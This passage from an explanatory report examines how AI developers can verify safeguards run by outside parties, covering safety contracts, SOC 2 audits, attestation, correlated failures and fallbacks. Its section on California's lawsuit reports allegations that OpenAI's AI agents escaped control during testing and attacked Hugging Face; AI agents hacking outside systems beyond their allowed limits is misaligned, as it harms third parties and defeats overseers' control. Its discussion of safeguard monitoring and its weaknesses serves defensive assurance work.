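The laws help least with compute monitoring and DNA screening, where the developer has no useful contract with the outside party. Those cases need rules that apply directly to the companies involved, and other industries provide precedents. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points to the EU's rules on chemicals that people can use to make bombs, which place duties on suppliers because of what a buyer might do. The paper also suggests borrowing traceability from food law, by having companies that modify an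 AI model keep records of the original and their changes. Such records would also help a court apply the control rule.

### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit will test how far a developer must answer for what its models do during testing. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

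The state relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. Neither claim requires a contract between OpenAI and the people it put at risk. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026, so they remain allegations.

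The state opens its complaint by arguing that AI companies must develop their models safely, and that people and organisations who use the internet shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. This resembles the rule that the developer answers for everything, but the opening doesn't mention suppliers. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own research environment, so a court could find OpenAI liable without deciding who answers for a contractor's mistake. The state has also sued 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets it add others later.

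The state's argument could still extend to outside test environments. It focuses on OpenAI's decision to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and a developer can make that decision whether it owns or rents the machines. The tests at Irregular were similar in this respect, but the state would find it harder to prove that a developer should have known about a wrong setting on another company's machine.

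That defence is weaker for the next developer. Blycha and colleagues argue that harm is legally foreseeable if a company could foresee the general kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee exactly how it would happen, and that published incidents count as warnings. A developer that now gives an outside tester a model with its classifiers turned off, without confirming that the machines are offline, can't easily claim that a break-in was unforeseeable.

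## How a developer can check a part it does not run

A developer can check whether an outside tester's machines are offline by trying to reach the internet from one of them. Most outside parts are harder to check. No quick test shows that an app store recognises teenagers or that a cloud company notices criminals, so the developer has to break its safety claim into smaller claims and find evidence for each.

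Suppose a developer claims that teenagers get the teen version of its chatbot. The claim holds if the store marks teenagers as minors and the app gives minors the teen version. The developer can test the app itself with accounts marked as minors, but it needs separate evidence about the store. Engineers call the whole argument, with its evidence, a safety case. (Anthropic's monitoring system uses the same name for its alerts, which are something else.)

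### Writing an assumption down

In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe a compact way to record such an argument. Each entry, which they call a safety contract, states what a part guarantees and what must be true of its surroundings for the guarantee to hold. Engineers then attach the evidence. Some guarantees hold everywhere, but others hold only in certain settings, which the entry has to specify. For example, a test passed in Texas, where the law requires stores to verify ages, is weak evidence about a state where users just type in a birthdate.

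This invented entry covers an age signal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim that depends on it | Teenagers get the teen version |
| Assumption | The store marks users under 18 as minors |
| Owner | The head of child safety, or the deputy if the post is empty |
| Error limit | The store marks at most 10% of minors as adults |
| Test | 300 teenagers, recruited with their parents' consent, open the app on their own phones; at most 21 may arrive marked as adults |
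| Test interval | Every three months, and within two weeks of any announced change to the store's age checks |
| Withdrawal | After a failed test, or if a test is two weeks overdue |
| Fallback | Switch off adult-only features for every account marked as adult without an ID check, until the user proves their age |

The test allows only 21 errors so that a store at the 10% limit is unlikely to pass by chance. If the store marked 10% of minors as adults, 300 teenagers would produce 30 errors on average, and the chance of 21 or fewer would be about 5%. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below the limit. The store in the earlier invented example, which marked 2,000 of 10,000 minors as adults, would produce about 60 errors and fail. But a store with a true rate of 6% would also fail about one test in five, so the owner should repeat the test after a narrow failure.

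The result is probably too favourable to the store, because a teenager who gave a false birthdate to get around his parents is unlikely to join a study that needs their consent. The developer could allow for this by setting a stricter limit.

Ownership should belong to a job rather than a named person, because people leave. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) examined a public agency's housing project in which three successive teams had worked on the AI system. Assigning an owner would also fill a gap in Anthropic's conditions for outside testers, which require someone to confirm that a test machine is isolated but don't specify who.

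When the assumption is withdrawn, the fallback has to start, and the owner has to tell everyone who relied on the assumption, such as a team that approved romantic roleplay believing that teenagers couldn't reach it. The expiry rule covers the more likely failure, in which nobody runs the test and everyone keeps trusting last year's result.

### How carmakers use parts designed for an unknown car

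A chipmaker often designs a safety-related part before it knows which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chipmaker has to guess what the car will need and what conditions the part will face. It builds the part to meet those guesses and lists them in a safety manual.

The carmaker then has to check the guesses against the real car. According to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, it must confirm that the part's assumed safety requirements match the car's and that the car meets the part's "assumptions of use". If either check fails, the carmaker must add another safety measure or reject the part. According to *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a manual from the chipmaker Microchip, the company that builds the part into a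 larger system is responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption. At Renesas, another chipmaker, an assumption that doesn't fit leads to an impact analysis.

ZVEI's worked example is a steering lock that must engage only when the car is stationary. The lock's software receives the car's speed from another unit over an internal network. If the unit wrongly reports that a parked car is moving, the lock stays open, which is safe. If it wrongly reports a speed of zero while the car is moving, the steering could lock on the road. The guideline therefore lets the software accept a reading of zero only if a checksum and a message counter show that the message arrived intact and in order. It also requires the incoming speed signal to meet the standard's strictest safety level.

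Age signals have a similar asymmetry. A false "adult" does more harm than a false "minor", so a developer should ask for better evidence before accepting "adult". The developer needs some assurance about the source, as the carmaker does, because a checksum would not catch a false birthdate that arrived intact.

An AI developer following the car industry's method would start by asking its suppliers for safety manuals. An identity verifier might state in its manual which countries' documents it can check, how many forgeries it accepted in tests, and what the customer must do with an uncertain result. Apple's and Google's pages for app developers explain what their age signals mean but don't appear to give error rates. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires developers and suppliers to agree on information and technical access, which could help developers get such details. The developer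 should also write its own manual for deployers, who build on its model much as carmakers build on a chip.

The method doesn't transfer perfectly, because a carmaker can test a batch of chips and then buy the same version for years, whereas an app store can change its service overnight. Šljivo and colleagues recommend reassessing all of a component's contracts when its design or the surrounding system changes, but a developer can do that only if it hears about the change. Users may also lie about their age to get access, a kind of deception that carmakers don't normally face when testing chips.

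### What a service audit leaves out

Companies that buy online services often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a supplier's controls for security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a type 2 report contains a description of the system, a statement by management, the auditor's opinion, and the tests and their results. The opinion covers the design of the controls and whether they worked throughout a stated period.

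An audit report always covers a past period, so a report on 2025 doesn't cover a setting that an engineer changed in January 2026. The auditor also judges the supplier against the supplier's own commitments to customers and a general set of criteria. If an identity verifier never promised to reject 99% of forged passports, a clean report wouldn't show that it does.

A supplier that relies on a subcontractor can include it in the audit or leave it out. Suppose the verifier hires another firm to compare faces. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests that firm's relevant controls. The firm has to agree to this, give the auditor access and share responsibility for the description of the system. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* notes that large infrastructure providers seldom cooperate to this extent, so the method is rare.

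With the carve-out method, the verifier's report describes the face-matching firm's service and lists the kinds of controls the verifier expects the firm to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. The auditor doesn't test those controls, so a developer that read only this report could easily mistake expected controls for tested ones. Scytale's *Carved Out vs Inclusive Method* explains that the verifier must still regularly obtain and review the firm's own SOC 2 report.

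A SOC 2 report can also list controls that the customer must supply. A developer using the verifier might have to protect its API key, close the accounts of employees who leave, and refuse access when a check returns no result. If the developer skips these, the audited controls may not protect it. An AI developer that took SOC 2 seriously would assign someone to each of these controls, collect reports from subcontractors that the audit excluded, and run its own tests to cover the time since the audit period ended.

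TechInformed reported that LiteLLM, the library whose malicious versions led to the Mercor breach, advertised both SOC 2 type 2 certification and certification under ISO 27001, a separate security standard. In its own account of the March 2026 attack, LiteLLM blamed a shared build environment, long-lived release credentials and a security scanner it had not locked to a known version. An auditor might reasonably have examined all three.

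TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Delve had handled LiteLLM's certification. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denies issuing fake reports and says that independent auditors write the final opinions. The allegations don't establish that LiteLLM's reports were false. But Delve said it had more than 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, so if the whistleblower is right, one firm may have weakened the evidence for hundreds of suppliers. IANS warns that the companies that relied on the certificates may bear the legal risk.

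LiteLLM promised to seek new certification with independent auditors. *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), published by Tetrate, which sells competing software, reports that LiteLLM shipped malware again on 21 October 2026. It is unclear whether LiteLLM had completed the new audits by then.

### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | When it goes stale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
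| Contractual promise | The supplier accepted a duty | When the contract ends or the terms change | Doesn't show that the part works |
| Audit report | The listed controls worked during a past period | From the last day of that period | May omit subcontractors and error rates |
| Developer's own test | The part handled the tested cases correctly | When the part or its users change | Real cases may be harder |
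| Live monitoring | The part is responding as expected now | Within minutes of the last result | Misses errors that look normal |
| Attestation | A genuine chip was running particular software | When the software or machine changes | Doesn't show that the software or its data is right |

A promise is still useful because it can give the developer the right to test the part. The developer's own tests usually provide the most direct evidence about whether a safeguard works. If an identity verifier rejects all 299 forged documents in an agreed test, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar forgeries is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The error rate may be higher in practice if criminals use better forgeries. The test documents must also look like ordinary applications, or the verifier's staff may check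 them more carefully than usual. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when the cars were being tested.

Live monitoring works best if the developer regularly sends a harmless request that ought to raise an alarm, then checks that the alarm arrives. Such a test, sent daily through the same route as the outside firms' traffic, would have exposed the fault in Anthropic's biological-misuse classifiers on the first day instead of after 11 months. The same test could improve Bedrock's blocking rule, which checks the customer's permission but not whether the monitor works. AWS would have to confirm each alarm to Anthropic, but the confirmation wouldn't reveal any customer's text.

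A developer can't use such tests to measure how often AWS misses real extortion gangs, because nobody knows how many there are. Compute monitoring and DNA screening are even harder to check, because the developer has no contract that would let it demand a test. The developer's safety case should mark these assumptions as untested and not depend on them.

### What attestation can and can't prove

Attestation lets a developer check software on a machine it never sees. When the machine starts, its processor computes a hash of the software. The hash changes if anyone alters the software. The developer sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old signed response.

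This could let Anthropic confirm that AWS's machines were running the approved misuse-monitoring software on Bedrock, without seeing what customers had typed. A bank could run the same check to confirm that the software scanning its text was the version an independent auditor had inspected.

An approved program can still contain a mistake, and the processor will sign its hash anyway. Attestation also doesn't show whether the program receives all the traffic it should. If AWS accidentally sent the monitor only half of a customer's requests, the signature would still be valid. For an age signal, attestation could prove that an iPhone was running Apple's genuine software, but that software would still report a false birthdate if one had been entered.

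The hardware also has weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly extracted signing keys from processors designed to protect them, at first mostly by exploiting flaws in how the processors run software. In 2025, several teams published attacks that used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about what the machine is running. Manufacturers can fix some flaws and cancel stolen keys, so the developer has to check that a key is still valid. But manufacturers generally don't promise protection against someone who can physically tamper with the machine.

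That exception matters a lot for external safety dependencies, because the organisation being checked usually has the machine. Attestation should still catch an honest mistake at AWS, and an employee there would have trouble defeating it remotely, but it is much weaker against a smuggler with a stolen chip in a private warehouse.

### When two safeguards fail together

Since every kind of evidence has gaps, a developer may add a second safeguard to compensate and hope that the two rarely fail at once. If each fails once in 100 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. This hundredfold improvement disappears quickly if the safeguards share a weakness.

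Suppose one use in 1,000 triggers a fault that defeats both safeguards, and each safeguard still fails in 1 use in 100 overall. In a million uses, each safeguard fails 10,000 times. The shared fault causes 1,000 of those failures, which leaves each safeguard with 9,000 failures of its own, spread over the other 999,000 uses. These coincide about 81 times (9,000 × 9,000 ÷ 999,000), so both safeguards fail in about 1,081 uses per million, or 1 in 925.

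| Safeguards | How often all of them fail together |
|---|---|
| Two, with no shared fault | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, with the shared fault | 1 in 925 |
| The same two, after making each one's own faults ten times rarer | About 1 in 999 |
| The same two, after halving the shared fault instead | About 1 in 1,720 |
| Three, all with the shared fault | About 1 in 999 |
| Three, one of them free of the shared fault | About 1 in 92,500 |

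Making each safeguard much better on its own or adding a third with the same weakness barely helps here. Halving the shared fault helps far more, even though that fault causes only a tenth of each safeguard's failures.

A developer can look for shared faults by listing everything that both safeguards use, such as a cloud region, a login service, an open-source library or a source of data. For example, an age estimator that gives weight to the birthdate on the user's account partly repeats the store's error. Car engineers call this kind of search dependent failure analysis, and Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) includes it among the safety analyses that should accompany a part designed without a specific car in mind.

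Testing the safeguards separately can't reveal a shared fault, because each would have a failure rate of 1 in 100 with or without it. The developer has to test them together, which takes many more tests. To show with 95% confidence that both fail together less than once in 10,000 uses, the developer needs about 30,000 joint tests without a double failure. Few developers could run that many with real teenagers or forged passports, so most claims of 1 in 10,000 depend on an untested assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

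### Parts that work alone but fail together

Harm can also occur when no part fails. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way components change one another's inputs and behaviour along a supply chain. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. The chatbot receives a crisis plan and answers accordingly, and the employee's momentary stress ends up in a formal report.

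The database retrieved relevant messages, the chatbot followed the plan it received, and even the classifier might have done well in a test on single messages. The problem came from combining them. In a short survey of published audits of language models, Neumann and Singh found that most examine either the model and its components separately or the finished application as a whole. Separate tests can miss the combined effect, while a test of the whole application may reveal it without showing which part to fix.

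Neumann and Singh ran no experiment, so their paper doesn't show how common such failures are. They propose research on ways to trace data as it passes between components, and they acknowledge that revealing too much about a safeguard could help attackers. Their argument still supports having the developer in the age-signal entry record which version of the chatbot each of the 300 teenagers gets, as well as which signal the phone sends. If a teenager arrives marked as a minor and still gets the adult version, the fault is in the app. Testing every combination is much harder with agents, because an agent may choose different outside tools for each task.

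### A framework for outside assessors

A developer can also hire an independent assessor, though the field has few common standards for these assessments. Kim and colleagues' framework is meant to supply them. It includes a chart of who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, interview questions for each role, a scale for grading both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. The lowest of its four overall grades is for systems the assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate. This grade is useful for outside safeguards, where an assessor may have little to examine and might otherwise treat a lack of evidence as a lack of problems.

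Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a large company's tool for labelling business documents, interviewing four people, and on the housing system, interviewing seven. The interviews revealed that managers had pushed for the document tool largely to show they were doing something with AI, and one employee described "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing system had no way to find out what effect it had on the people seeking help.

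Six specialists in AI assurance or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the framework. They mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and three suggested changes for companies that build on another company's model. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

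These are early results. The researchers collected no data, code or performance records from either system, and the company had already retired the document tool. Neither trial seems to have examined a safeguard that another company ran. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work. The trials suggest that structured interviews can expose poor decisions, but they don't show that the framework makes systems safer. An interview might not have revealed Irregular's open connection, since everyone involved might have believed the machines were offline.

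### Incident notice and fallback

Testing every 90 days leaves a long time for a fault to do harm. If the fault is equally likely to start on any day, it will last 45 days on average before the next test finds it. A contract that requires the supplier to report a fault within 24 hours of discovering it can shorten this, but only if the supplier is looking for faults and finds them before the next test.

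A supplier should have to report suspected failures as well as confirmed ones, because establishing the cause may take weeks. The notification terms should also name someone at the developer who can act on a warning at night. If several developers share a supplier, the supplier should warn all of them at once. Customers need to warn suppliers too. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommends that deployers report the actual effects of AI systems to developers, and lists incident reports among the ways to share this information.

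After a warning, the developer needs a fallback whose side effects it can accept. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 accounts, the fallback in the age-signal entry would remove adult-only features from 1,900 of the 2,000 minors whom the store had marked as adults, but also from 45,000 real adults. A manager worried about complaints might delay, so the owner should have authority to start the fallback without anyone's approval. If a third of those adults tried to prove their age on the first day, the identity verifier would have 15,000 extra checks to do. The developer should find out in advance whether the verifier could handle them.

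A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the part it replaces. This one relies on the store's ID check to identify adults, so it would be useless if that check had broken. The developer would then have to either use an outside verifier that doesn't use the store's records or switch off the adult features for everyone.

### The cost to small developers

Much of this work costs the same however many users a developer has. If each of the 300 teenagers receives $50, four tests a year cost $60,000, not counting staff time. A company with five million users would pay about a cent per user a year, but one with 20,000 would pay $3. The small company is also less likely to persuade a large supplier to accept special terms, answer its questions or let in its auditor.

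Small developers could share the cost. Ten of them could commission one study of an app store's age signals for $6,000 each per year. The result wouldn't fit all ten equally well, because a romantic roleplay app probably attracts more teenagers who lie about their age than a spreadsheet assistant does. A mistake in the study would also mislead all ten.

Audit reports already spread costs this way, since one report can serve all of a supplier's customers. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, an opinion piece, proposes similar reports for each layer of the AI supply chain, starting with the companies that make the models. Small deployers would then not have to investigate Anthropic or OpenAI themselves. But small suppliers would have to pay for audits too, and according to Inc., certification can decide whether a company wins a large contract. That gives a start-up a strong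 reason to choose the fastest and cheapest auditor.

A small developer can often save more by removing the need for an outside safeguard. For example, if its homework chatbot has no adult features, the developer can give everyone the version that is safe for a 13-year-old, so a false birthdate will make little difference.
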